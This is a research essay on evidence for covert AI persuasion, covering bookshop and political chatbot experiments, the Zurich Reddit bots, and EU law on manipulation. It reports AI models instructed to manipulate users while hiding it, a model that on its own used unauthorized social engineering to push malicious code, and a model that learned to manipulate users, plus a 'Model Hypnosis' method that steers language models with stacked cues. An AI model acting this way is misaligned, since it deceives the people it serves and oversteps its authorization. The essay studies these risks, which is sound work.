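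An experiment could similarly vary the number and quality of a chatbot's claims. Each participant would get either five or 25 claims, all rated strong or all rated weak by a separate group. Neutral background information would keep the conversations equally long, and every reply would take the same time to arrive. Half the participants would know they had to defend their opinion afterward, while the other half would do a distracting task during the conversation.

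If people treat the number of claims as a cue, 25 weak claims should persuade them much more than five, especially when they are distracted. If people weigh the content, adding strong claims should help, but adding weak ones should achieve little and might even put attentive people off.

The experiment could also test whether a long list works because it is more likely to contain one convincing argument. Afterward, each person would name the claim that had persuaded them most, and the chatbot would retract it. Their opinion should move most of the way back if that claim caused most of the change, but hardly at all if they were responding to the number of claims, since 24 of the 25 would remain.

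## Can AI steer people who do not notice the attempt?

People in most chatbot experiments know they will be discussing an issue, so they can prepare for an argument. Someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a thriller has less reason to be wary. They can read the whole answer, but they may not know that the chatbot has instructions to sell a particular book. In other cases users may not notice that the AI's words have affected them, for example when a writing assistant suggests how to finish a sentence.

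### Selling books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested covert product promotion in an imitation online bookshop. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books browsed a catalog of 5,495 real titles and picked one to receive afterward. The researchers chose a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored" and told only one group about it. Some people used a search engine, and the rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. Whenever the chatbot searched the catalog, it received the five titles closest to the request, one of which was sponsored.

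About 400 people used each version of the shop:

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

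For the detection score, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. The score is the share of the books each person named that were sponsored, averaged across people, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

Putting sponsored books first did little to raise the share of people who chose one above the roughly 20% expected by chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade people made a large difference, and none of the five models was detectably more persuasive than the others. Only 22.3% of the people who used the persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, although those who did could usually name the sponsored books.

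Hiding the sales pitch made it less effective. Compared with the chatbot that only put sponsored books first, the persuasive chatbot got an extra 34 people in 100 to choose a sponsored book, and the secretive one an extra 14. The persuasive and secretive versions ran a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison between them a little less secure. Based on the transcripts, the secretive chatbot apparently became harder to detect by using effective tactics less. It wrote only 29 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, while the persuasive one wrote 67 more. It also gave fewer warnings about rival books and less often explained why a sponsored book suited the particular reader. Such differences in tactics and language statistically account for over 90% of the gap between the two versions.

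The persuasive chatbot praised nearly every sponsored book in superlatives, so the analysis cannot show whether the praise helped. The strongest predictors of success were expressing doubts about the other books and describing them so flatly that few people would want to read them. Salvi and colleagues caution that these are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation.

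People could also swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between versions. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbot had produced "genuine conviction", but I doubt the data support this.

That seems too strong. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of people preferred a dollar to their book, so most evidently did not care much which one they had picked. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it the first time.

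The experiment also asked people not to look the books up online. In a real shop they could read reviews and would be spending their own money. But a real advertiser would promote books that suited the reader instead of choosing them at random, which could make the chatbot more effective.

### Assistants with harmful goals

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an assistant could talk people into choices that would hurt them. The 233 participants read about imaginary situations, such as buying a fitness tracker on a budget or falling out with a close friend. Each situation came with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful fitness tracker options included a suspiciously cheap one with hardly any reviews and one with a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget. After the quarrel, the harmful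 options were to withdraw, to vent or to blame oneself.

People rated the options, exchanged at least ten messages with a GPT-4o assistant, and rated them again. One version of the assistant tried to help. A second had secret instructions to promote a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of established manipulation tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

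| Assistant | Switched to a harmful option, purchases | Switched to a harmful option, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% or 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Secret goal | 61.4% or 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Secret goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The paper gives two different figures in two places, but the gap is large either way.)

The list of tactics made no difference to how often people switched. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough, without sophisticated psychology. However, the version without the list still had each participant's personality traits and instructions to consider the person's vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. GPT-4o's training data must also have covered charm and guilt. The experiment therefore shows that a list of tactics adds little to what the model already has, but it doesn't show whether the tactics themselves work.

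Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 13.2% of people using the version without the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% of those using the version with it. These percentages represent only about 5 and 11 people, so the difference may be due to chance, but it fits the bookshop results, in which stronger persuasion was also easier to notice.

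The participants in this experiment made hypothetical choices, so they risked neither their money nor their friendships. They chose for an imaginary person, among products such as fitness trackers with no brand names, and the assistant was almost their only adviser. The experiment is good evidence that people who trust an assistant will follow bad advice, but it offers only weak evidence of how often they would do so with their own savings.

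### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

By contrast, the best test of covert political persuasion found little effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups in a preregistered field experiment. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

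Eight weeks of covert arguments changed attitudes by 0.034 SD, while a single open conversation changed them by 0.36 SD. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 1,050 people, and an effect of 0.034 SD would be hard to distinguish from no effect.

All three groups came from the same pool of people and faced the same policy. One open conversation changed opinions a good deal, so fixed prior opinions can't explain why the covert chatbot failed. The most likely reason is that it seldom got the chance to argue. People use chatbots to fix spreadsheets and plan dinners, and few bring up economic policy.

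If a covert argument worked as well as the open conversation, then by a rough calculation, a single such conversation with about one user in eleven would have produced an average effect of 0.034 SD in Kalla's experiment. Hiding the aim may also weaken the argument. If it reduces the effect by 60%, as it did in the bookshop, the figure rises to about one user in four. Accounting for fading would raise both figures further, because some of the covert arguments came weeks before the experiment ended.

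Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. This is a strong argument against using Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI beat champion debaters to predict how chatbots will affect elections. The argument is weaker for people who do ask chatbots about politics. A chatbot could also raise the subject itself, though users who wanted help with something else would probably find that odd.

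In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues more broadly that any campaign or intelligence agency can now use an AI that out-persuades experts, yet there is no evidence of this working in the real world. This argument is weak on its own, because nobody would notice a one-point shift in an election result without a randomized experiment. Kalla's experiment is much better evidence because it could have detected a large covert effect and did not find one.

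### Why books were easier than politics

The bookshop chatbot changed the choices of about a third of its users in one sitting, while the political chatbot had almost no effect in eight weeks. Several differences between the experiments probably contributed to this gap, but nobody has varied them one at a time.

People who want a thriller rarely have a settled view about which of five similar thrillers to read, so the bookshop chatbot only had to create a slight preference for its book. By contrast, Kalla's chatbot had to argue people out of a view they already held before it could change their answer to a yes-or-no question.

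The size of the stakes is a less convincing explanation than it seems. Ticking a different box in a survey about economic policy has no consequences for the respondent, so the stakes are even lower than in choosing a book that most people would trade for a dollar. Political opinions are hard to change mainly because people have held them for a while, have reasons for them, and may share them with friends and family.

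Differences in exposure and timing matter more. Every user of the bookshop chatbot asked about books, heard its case for the sponsored title, and chose a book within minutes. Some users of the political chatbot may never have heard its political arguments. Those who did could forget them, read the news, or talk to someone who disagreed before answering the final questions. Even when AI persuades people in an open debate, most of the effect is gone within a year.

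The bookshop chatbot also chose which books to show and how to describe each one, so it could make a rival book look dull by writing one lifeless sentence about it. A political chatbot has no such control over what its users know about taxes or the minimum wage.

If these explanations are right, covert persuasion is most dangerous when people ask an AI for a recommendation, know little about the options, and act immediately. Choosing a hotel fits this description better than choosing a political party. A first-time voter asking a chatbot about an obscure local ballot measure might also fit, but Kalla's experiment tested only one policy, so its result may not apply to such cases.

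### Finishing your sentences

A writing assistant can try to steer users right away, because they are already writing about the subject. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had configured to favor one side. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the finished posts.

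The assistant affected what people wrote, which is unsurprising, since accepting a suggestion is easier than composing a sentence. It also affected the opinions they gave in a survey right afterward, when it was no longer making suggestions. The survey was too soon after the writing to show whether the change lasted.

Later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar shifts on other social issues, and most participants did not realize that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not remove the effect. In open political conversations, by contrast, warnings and disclosure can reduce persuasion, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). Perhaps a warning helps people discount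 someone else's argument but is less useful once the words are part of their own essay.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) attributes the influence to a change in how people come up with ideas. People writing alone search their memory, but with an assistant they shift to judging and elaborating the ideas it suggests. While they are deciding whether to accept one argument, they may never think of another that would have occurred to them a few seconds later. Even writers who reject every suggestion they dislike can end up with a post built around the assistant's topics.

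Chatbots can sway users through bias that nobody intended. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports research in which people's opinions shifted after they used chatbots to learn about history. A company could introduce such bias on purpose, and users would have difficulty telling whether it was intended.

### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. For each post, language models wrote sixteen replies and an AI judge chose one through a tournament. For some replies, the system first inferred the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The accounts also claimed false identities, including that of a trauma counselor. When the forum's moderators revealed the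 experiment in April 2025, users were furious, Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers withdrew their draft paper.

According to an early summary of the results, the AI comments changed users' minds three to six times as often as human comments did, as measured by "deltas", which users award to comments that have changed their view. But nobody randomly assigned posts to human or AI commenters, and a judge chose each AI comment from sixteen drafts, which few people do before posting. Forum members also pointed out that some users who awarded deltas could have been bots.

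*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) examines the tactics in 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released. About 43% claimed an identity or personal experience, and 46% referred to the identity of the person they were answering or of some other group. Three-quarters cited outside sources such as studies or laws, and 93% contained open disagreement. In earlier research on the same forum, most human counterarguments made no claim to authority.

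This evidence shows what the AI accounts wrote but doesn't measure what worked. The archive does not show which model or version of the system produced each comment, and Jaidka and Ahmed had no human replies from the same discussions for comparison. They also used another language model to look for cues to mental shortcuts, and it flagged 44% of comments as encouraging readers to judge how common something is from a vivid example. They also call confirmation bias "especially prevalent", but their table reports it in only 24% of comments. A vivid example in a comment does not prove that it swayed a reader, and human debaters often use vivid examples too.

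The experiment was also less covert than its reputation suggests, because everyone who posts on r/ChangeMyView expects strangers to try to persuade them. The users didn't know that the stranger was a machine or that the counselor did not exist. Inventing the counselor was an ordinary lie, like making up a statistic.

Posing as a person may not have been an advantage. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change a machine's mind. In an earlier experiment on unfounded beliefs, calling the AI a human expert made no significant difference, so being seen as an AI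 may make it more persuasive only on subjects people don't feel strongly about.

### Is any of this associative?

Most of these effects have a simpler explanation than automatic associations. A reader who sees warnings about four thrillers but not the fifth has a reason to choose the fifth.

The reason is bad only because the chatbot slanted the descriptions. *Just the facts* found something similar in conversations about conspiracy theories. When GPT-4 had no instructions to persuade and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, belief in the theories still fell by 11.6 points out of 100, about as much as when it tried to persuade. An AI with a hidden aim could therefore do much of its persuading by choosing which facts to mention.

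The superlatives in the bookshop are the most likely example of an automatic effect, since they could work by evaluative conditioning. But conditioning probably could not explain the whole result. If the appeal of a book follows a bell curve, raising its share of choices from 26.8% to 61.2% requires a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations, well above the usual effect of conditioning, even on ratings.

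Kalla's experiment could have produced an illusory truth effect, because the chatbot could return to the same position for weeks. The chatbot barely influenced people, but this is only weak evidence against the effect, since the position may have come up too rarely.

Writing assistants come closer to exploiting associations. A suggested phrase brings an idea to mind before the writer asks for it, and that idea leads to others. However, Williams-Ceci and colleagues also showed some people the same suggestions as ordinary text, which had less influence than the assistant did. Bringing ideas to mind therefore does not fully explain the assistant's influence. People may also come to believe an argument because they have just made it themselves.

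*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports the most direct attempt to use involuntary responses. A chatbot adapted its replies to the listener's heart rate and pupil size, sometimes without telling them. The estimated gain in attitude change was 0.57 points (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). Only 24 people took part, with four conversations each, so the result calls for the same caution as the early priming experiments. Even if the gain is real, a racing heart shows only that something affected the listener, which could be a soothing tone or a good argument.

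## Which manipulation threats does the evidence support?

Warnings about AI manipulation often mix up four threats. The evidence is best for the threat that an AI could talk people into things while hiding its aim. An AI might also find small visible effects, but these matter mainly if it can apply them to millions of people. There is almost no good evidence that an AI could control people with cues they can't perceive. The fourth threat, that an AI might discover stimuli far stronger than any psychologists know of, is speculation, though there is a serious argument for it.

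### Hidden cues that control behavior

People who fear hidden cues assume that behavioral priming works and that a machine could do it better. In a 2026 article on ethical guidelines for AI negotiation agents, Smolinski and colleagues warn that such agents could exploit "unconscious priming far more precisely" than people can. In a reply on his blog, *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026), Ulrich Schimmack points out that their article cites the 1996 walking experiment without mentioning that other researchers failed to reproduce it.

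The 52 independent replications of behavioral priming found an average effect of practically zero, so there is little effect for a more precise system to exploit. Greater precision could still help if a cue pushed some people one way and others the opposite way, but nobody has shown how to tell those people apart in advance.

Schimmack also asks why a negotiating agent would need hidden cues. A seller can openly call an offer scarce, safe or prestigious, and people knowingly pay more for an Apple product because they think Apple is cool. An AI can choose which facts to emphasize, flatter the buyer or create urgency without hidden cues. A negotiator can also try anchoring, the pull of an opening number on later judgments, by naming a high price first. The Many Labs project found even larger effects for anchoring than for gain and loss framing.

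Schimmack is right about the evidence, but his own prediction also goes beyond it. He suggests that AI may become "exceptionally effective at personalized persuasion". In the largest experiment, however, personalizing a political conversation added only 0.4 points out of 100. Personal information may be more useful in a negotiation. An agent that knows the buyer's deadline, or the most they can pay, can hold out for a better price without changing the buyer's mind.

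The case that hidden cues are a real threat would become much stronger if several independent teams, each with a preregistered plan and thousands of participants, found that a cue nobody could detect changed what people bought with their own money. The effect would have to appear on ordinary phones and last at least until checkout.

### Small effects on millions of people

A persuader with a large enough audience doesn't need a strong effect. Web companies already find slightly better headlines and colors by testing them, but it's still unclear how large the total effect of such improvements can be.

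Suppose optimization improves a message by 0.02 SD, about what a search through 1,000 variants might gain with 400 people per variant. The bell curve has a height of about 0.4 at its center, so near an even split the shift changes 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 of all choices, or 0.8 percentage points. Among 10 million people, that is 80,000 choices. The same improvement can be worth much less in other circumstances:

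| Situation | Extra choices among 10 million people |
|---|---|
| Even split, no competing optimization | 80,000 |
| Only 5% would have chosen the option anyway | 21,000 |
| Even split, and a rival gains 0.015 SD the other way | 20,000 |
| Even split, and a rival gains the same 0.02 SD | 0 |
| Even split, but the effect shrinks a hundredfold outside the survey | 800 |

The last row uses Hewitt and colleagues' estimate of how much smaller the effects of political ads are in a real campaign.

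Even so, small effects can decide close contests. In the 2020 US presidential election, Joe Biden's leads in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin totaled about 43,000 votes out of nearly 12 million cast. Each voter who switches sides changes the lead by two, so about 22,000 switches in the right places would have erased all three leads. That is roughly 0.2% of the voters, or a shift of 0.005 SD on election day. To produce that shift in votes, a campaign would need a much larger effect as measured in a survey.

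Online shopping suits this kind of optimization better, because people often choose within minutes of seeing the message and then choose again the following week. If 10 million people shop weekly and the 0.8-point gain doesn't wear off, the seller gets more than 4 million extra purchases a year. Each shopper would make a different choice only about once in 125 weeks. The seller can therefore gain a lot with very little influence over any one customer, who would have no reason to notice or complain.

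Rivals cancel each other's gains only if they have similar tools, money and access to the audience. According to Tadepalli, campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans accounted for about 90%. Republicans then did worse than the polls had predicted, which Tadepalli takes as a sign that the ads didn't work. But the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, an error that could easily hide a half-point benefit from the ads. Buying AI-generated ads also isn't the same as testing thousands of variants.

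Cancellation also applies only to what the rivals are competing over. Two snack companies with equally good ads may keep the same market shares while both sell more snacks. A platform that promotes its own products may have no rival on the page.

Companies could measure how these gains add up by withholding optimized messages from a random group of users for a year. If the difference in purchases between that group and other users kept growing, the threat would be larger than calculated. If the difference shrank, people would probably be getting used to the messages.

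### Conversations with a hidden aim

A persuader with a hidden aim first needs a conversation about the relevant subject. The bookshop chatbot always had such a conversation, but Kalla's covert political chatbot probably rarely did, and it had almost no effect.

It is generally harder to get people's attention than to persuade them once they are in a conversation, as Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Some 2026 campaigns used chatbots to text voters. In one that Tadepalli cites, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 17 to 34 people for every 10,000 targeted. If each long conversation worked as well as Kalla's open one, which changed about 21 answers in 100, the campaign would win over four to seven of those people. Even that may be too high, because people who text with a campaign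 for an hour probably include many who already support it.

The cost of reaching people also limits the savings from AI. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. This is a saving of only a quarter to a half, even though the AI itself costs almost nothing.

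The company behind a popular assistant doesn't have to find an audience, because users start the conversations themselves. The threat therefore depends at least as much on who controls the assistant's instructions as on how well it argues. A shopping assistant with millions of users and undisclosed sponsors is more worrying than a highly persuasive campaign chatbot with no audience.

*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists real-world cases of deception. State-linked groups have used AI to create false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies, and extremists have used it to expand recruitment. These reports show that people are trying to use AI in these ways, but, as AISI acknowledges, they don't show how effective the AI was.

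This threat would seem less serious if the bookshop chatbot's advantage disappeared in a real shop, where customers can read reviews and spend their own money. It would seem more serious if a covert chatbot could sway people who asked it how to vote on an issue they knew little about.

### Stimuli nobody has discovered

The failure of behavioral priming is little evidence about stimuli nobody has tried, and a large enough search might find an exceptionally strong one. Similarly, image classifiers seemed reliable until researchers reported in 2013 that they were vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

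A second argument is that weak cues might add up. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, demonstrated this in language models. They wrote a short story about a morning walk and followed it with an unrelated question, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones. Then they:

1. wrote several paraphrases of each sentence in the story;
2. gave a model thousands of random combinations and recorded its answers;
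3. estimated how much each paraphrase pushed the answer toward "yes" or "no";
4. built a new version of the story from paraphrases that pushed the same way.

In the main example, both versions of the story described the same walk, but the model Qwen3-8B answered "no" with 94% probability after the original and "yes" with 99.93% probability after the new one.

The effects roughly add up on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". The change from 6% to 99.93% is about 10 units on this scale, or an average of 1.7 for each of the story's six sentences. A push of 1.7 would move an evenly split answer to about 84% "yes", but no single sentence could have produced the full change in the model's answer.

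If cues added up the same way in people, 20 cues that each had an effect of 0.02 SD would together produce a shift of 0.4 SD, enough to change about 16 choices in 100 when people are split almost evenly. A platform could test all 20 at once by showing 160,000 people messages that each contained a random half of the cues, then comparing the people who saw each cue with those who didn't. The standard error of each cue's estimated effect would be 0.005 SD.

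This is the best argument for the threat, but it assumes that people respond like language models. Researchers can put the same question to an unchanged copy of a model thousands of times, while a person remembers being asked, gets bored and may talk to a friend before deciding. The platform would learn only how cues work on average, and those averages may change, as they did for political ads between 2018 and 2020.

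Web companies have also spent years combining small improvements, which they test on many millions of users. This has raised revenue, but there is no public evidence that they have found a trigger that overrides what people want. However, most of the tests involved page designs and short texts, which are very different from a video that an AI generates for one viewer.

### Predictions of superhuman persuasion

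Leading figures in AI expect it to become much more persuasive. In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that many people would "get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences", and that he might be one of them. Neither post explained how such persuasion would work.

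*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), published by the research organization Forethought, gives a more detailed forecast that doesn't involve any unknown trigger. It defines superhuman persuasion as being meaningfully better than the best humans in several important ways. Linch's examples include an AI much better than Bill Clinton at politics, rather than "hypnosis machines". Such a system could lie, choose misleading facts, build long relationships and change what people believe others will do. For example, it might persuade each general that all the others support a coup. These abilities would make the threat from conversation much worse.

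In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch ranks the persuasiveness of current AI between that of professionals and the best humans in laboratory conversations, but only between that of ordinary people and professionals in the real world. One reason for the lower real-world ranking is that industries that depend on persuasion have adopted AI about as fast as other office work, and much more slowly than software companies have. Linch also doubts that the AI's success in raising money for Save the Children would carry over to ordinary donations, because participants were giving only fractions of a pound.

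Tadepalli and Simon put more weight on the lack of visible effects. Both acknowledge that chatbots changed people's candidate preferences during recent elections in the US, Canada and Poland, and did so more effectively than typical political ads. But Tadepalli argues that experiments are persuasion in "easy mode", because participants have agreed to pay attention. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, from 2024, described five campaigns. Some operators had ChatGPT reply to their own posts because other people weren't replying, and none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale for how far an operation spreads.

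That report is limited evidence because it covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and the models have improved enormously since then. The main disagreement is whether attention will remain a bottleneck as AI improves. A more capable AI might also become good at attracting an audience, as some celebrities and cult leaders are. But people have limited time, and other AI systems would be competing for it. The absence of large effects is decent evidence that no campaign had an irresistible stimulus in 2026, but weaker evidence about what will be possible in 2028.

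An early sign of such a stimulus would be AI-generated material that clearly outperformed the best human-made equivalents on people new to the system. So far, images generated to excite the amygdala have only matched the best existing photographs. It would be more alarming if independent teams could reproduce an effect that persisted after people learned exactly what the stimulus was and why they were seeing it.

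### Persuading the shopping agent instead

A person's AI shopping agent may be easier to sway than the person. SmarterArticles' *One Sad Paragraph* (2026) describes an experiment in which three commercial models bought groceries from a simulated Walmart catalog. Over 2,250 runs, agents that had just read about events such as a car crash or a battle chose less healthy food than those that had read something dull, by 1.07 to 2.05 standard deviations. This resembles behavioral priming, which hasn't worked reliably in people. The figures aren't comparable with effects on people because runs of the same model may vary much less than people do.

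Sellers can practice on a copy of the agent's model as often as they like. Boix-Adsera and Tessler found that cues chosen for one model often pushed others in the same direction, and that some of the newest models were susceptible too. Claude Sonnet 5 went from never saying it was conscious to always saying so, depending on which ten animals came before the question. Even without such cues, some agents in the simulated negotiations of *The Automated but Risky Game* overspent or accepted unreasonable deals.

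### How developers and officials define the risk

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, define manipulation by how it works. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, while manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. They also distinguish harm caused by the outcome, such as a bad purchase, from harm caused by the process itself. By this definition, the bookshop chatbot was manipulative if it misrepresented the other books, even if the customer enjoyed the sponsored one.

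In their safety frameworks, companies give more weight to the scale of the consequences. OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four main risks in its first framework, from 2023. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the list and said it would address the risk through usage rules and other policies.

Google moved in the opposite direction that September by adding "harmful manipulation" to its framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". That would exclude the bookshop, where the stakes were low, and probably also a shift of 0.02 SD. Google DeepMind (2026) calls its threshold for this risk "exploratory". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the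 April 2026 version, criticizes the framework as a whole for relying on the company's internal judgment with little outside accountability.

The *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation under misuse, which fits a campaign or a scammer but not a model that starts manipulating people on its own. AISI reports that during its testing in the summer of 2026, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering, without authorization, to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The model trained to win approval from simulated users also learned to manipulate them without being told to. Google DeepMind's tests do cover part of this problem, because they measure a model's propensity to manipulate as well as its success.

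Developers of the most capable AI models who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this risk as the use of persuasion, deception or personalized targeting to strategically distort the behavior or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It emphasizes long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. This description fits the best-supported threats better than Google's definition does. It could cover an assistant with a hidden sponsor, and perhaps even a shift of 0.8 percentage points if it affected enough people.

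## Do laws on covert persuasion cover the techniques that work?

The EU's code of practice binds only the developers who sign it. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act applies much more widely. It bans some kinds of covert persuasion by any company or public body that sells or uses an AI system in the EU, and companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the ban applies only if the persuasion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and the covert techniques with the best evidence that they work usually do little harm to each person. Ordinary consumer law doesn't require significant harm and covers some of these techniques better.

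### What Article 5(1)(a) bans

The ban took effect on February 2, 2025. The main guide to its meaning, the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, came out two days later. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes on its page *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are non-binding and that authorities must assess each case individually.

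A practice is illegal only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of "materially distorting" behavior. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
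4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition is broad. The Act doesn't define "subliminal", but the European Commission applies the term to techniques that leave people unaware of an influence, of how it works or of its effect on their decisions. Its examples include images that flash by too quickly to notice, sounds too quiet to hear, and misdirection, which draws attention away from something a person could easily have seen. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or personal weaknesses, for example with background sounds that make users anxious. Deceptive techniques rely on false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice.

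The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The Commission points out that an AI system can learn manipulative behavior from its training data or because people's feedback rewards it, as happened to the small model that learned to please simulated users. The ban doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions. It also exempts research before a product's launch, but a company that tests messages on real customers can't rely on that exemption.

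The third condition excludes minor influences. An informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI might be affecting the choice. Regulators normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, an approach the Commission takes from consumer law. If the manipulation is highly personalized, they can consider its effect on a specific individual instead.

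There is no set effect size at which a distortion becomes material, because the average-person test is a legal judgment, not a statistical one. It would be hard to argue that an optimized message impairs the average person's judgment if it changes only eight decisions in 1,000. The bookshop chatbot got an extra 34 people in 100 to choose a sponsored book. Most people would still have chosen the same type of book, sponsored or unsponsored, without the sales pitch, but a regulator could reasonably call an effect that large material.

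The last condition is the hardest to meet. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, but excludes minor injuries such as bruises. It tells regulators to consider how many people a system harms, how badly and for how long, and whether those people are especially vulnerable. But it also says the individual effects must always be "material and significant in each case", so a system that tricked 10 million people out of a dollar each would probably escape the ban. The Commission wants regulators to read the prohibitions narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

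The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems but rolled back nothing already in force. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes new prohibitions, starting December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also give the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. Paul, Weiss also mentions formal investigations, but these concern sexualized images, not covert persuasion, so they won't settle how much distortion or harm Article 5(1)(a) requires.

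### Four cases

The table applies the last three conditions to four kinds of persuasion and splits the picture into two versions. The entries are my reading of the text, and a court could disagree.

| Case | Banned technique | Material distortion of an informed decision | Significant harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft drink's name flashed for 20 milliseconds | Yes, subliminal | Objective yes, effect doubtful | No |
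| Product picture with flattering light | Doubtful | Probably not | No |
| House picture with an invented pool | Yes, deceptive | Probably | Possible if the buyer loses a lot of money |
| Shopping chatbot that hides a sponsor | Yes, deceptive or manipulative | Probably | Not for a book, possible for a loan |
| Political chatbot that hides its aim | Probably | Objective yes, effect probably small | Doubtful |

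Flashing the name is the clearest example of a banned technique and the least likely to work. An advertiser who does this certainly has the objective of changing what people buy. But the Commission also requires a plausible causal link between the technique and people's behavior, and regulators should consider "existing scientific knowledge" when they judge whether an effect is likely. The weak evidence for subliminal advertising would therefore help the advertiser. If the app flashed the name of a high-interest lender instead, the potential harm would increase but the causal link would be no stronger.

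For an optimized picture, a lot depends on whether the edit shows something false. Better lighting is a normal part of product photography, even if an AI chose it after 30 rounds of comparisons. An invented pool gives buyers false information about the house, but it may still cause little harm, because most people visit a house before buying it. Someone who books a hotel for the pool is less likely to check beforehand, but a disappointing vacation probably isn't a significant harm either.

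The sponsored chatbot meets every condition except harm. It slanted its descriptions of the books, and in one version it had instructions to hide what it was doing. Customers couldn't make an informed decision about its advice because they didn't know it favored certain books. But the books were cheap, so any harm was small. The same chatbot could break the law if it steered people toward a bad mortgage or an ineffective medicine.

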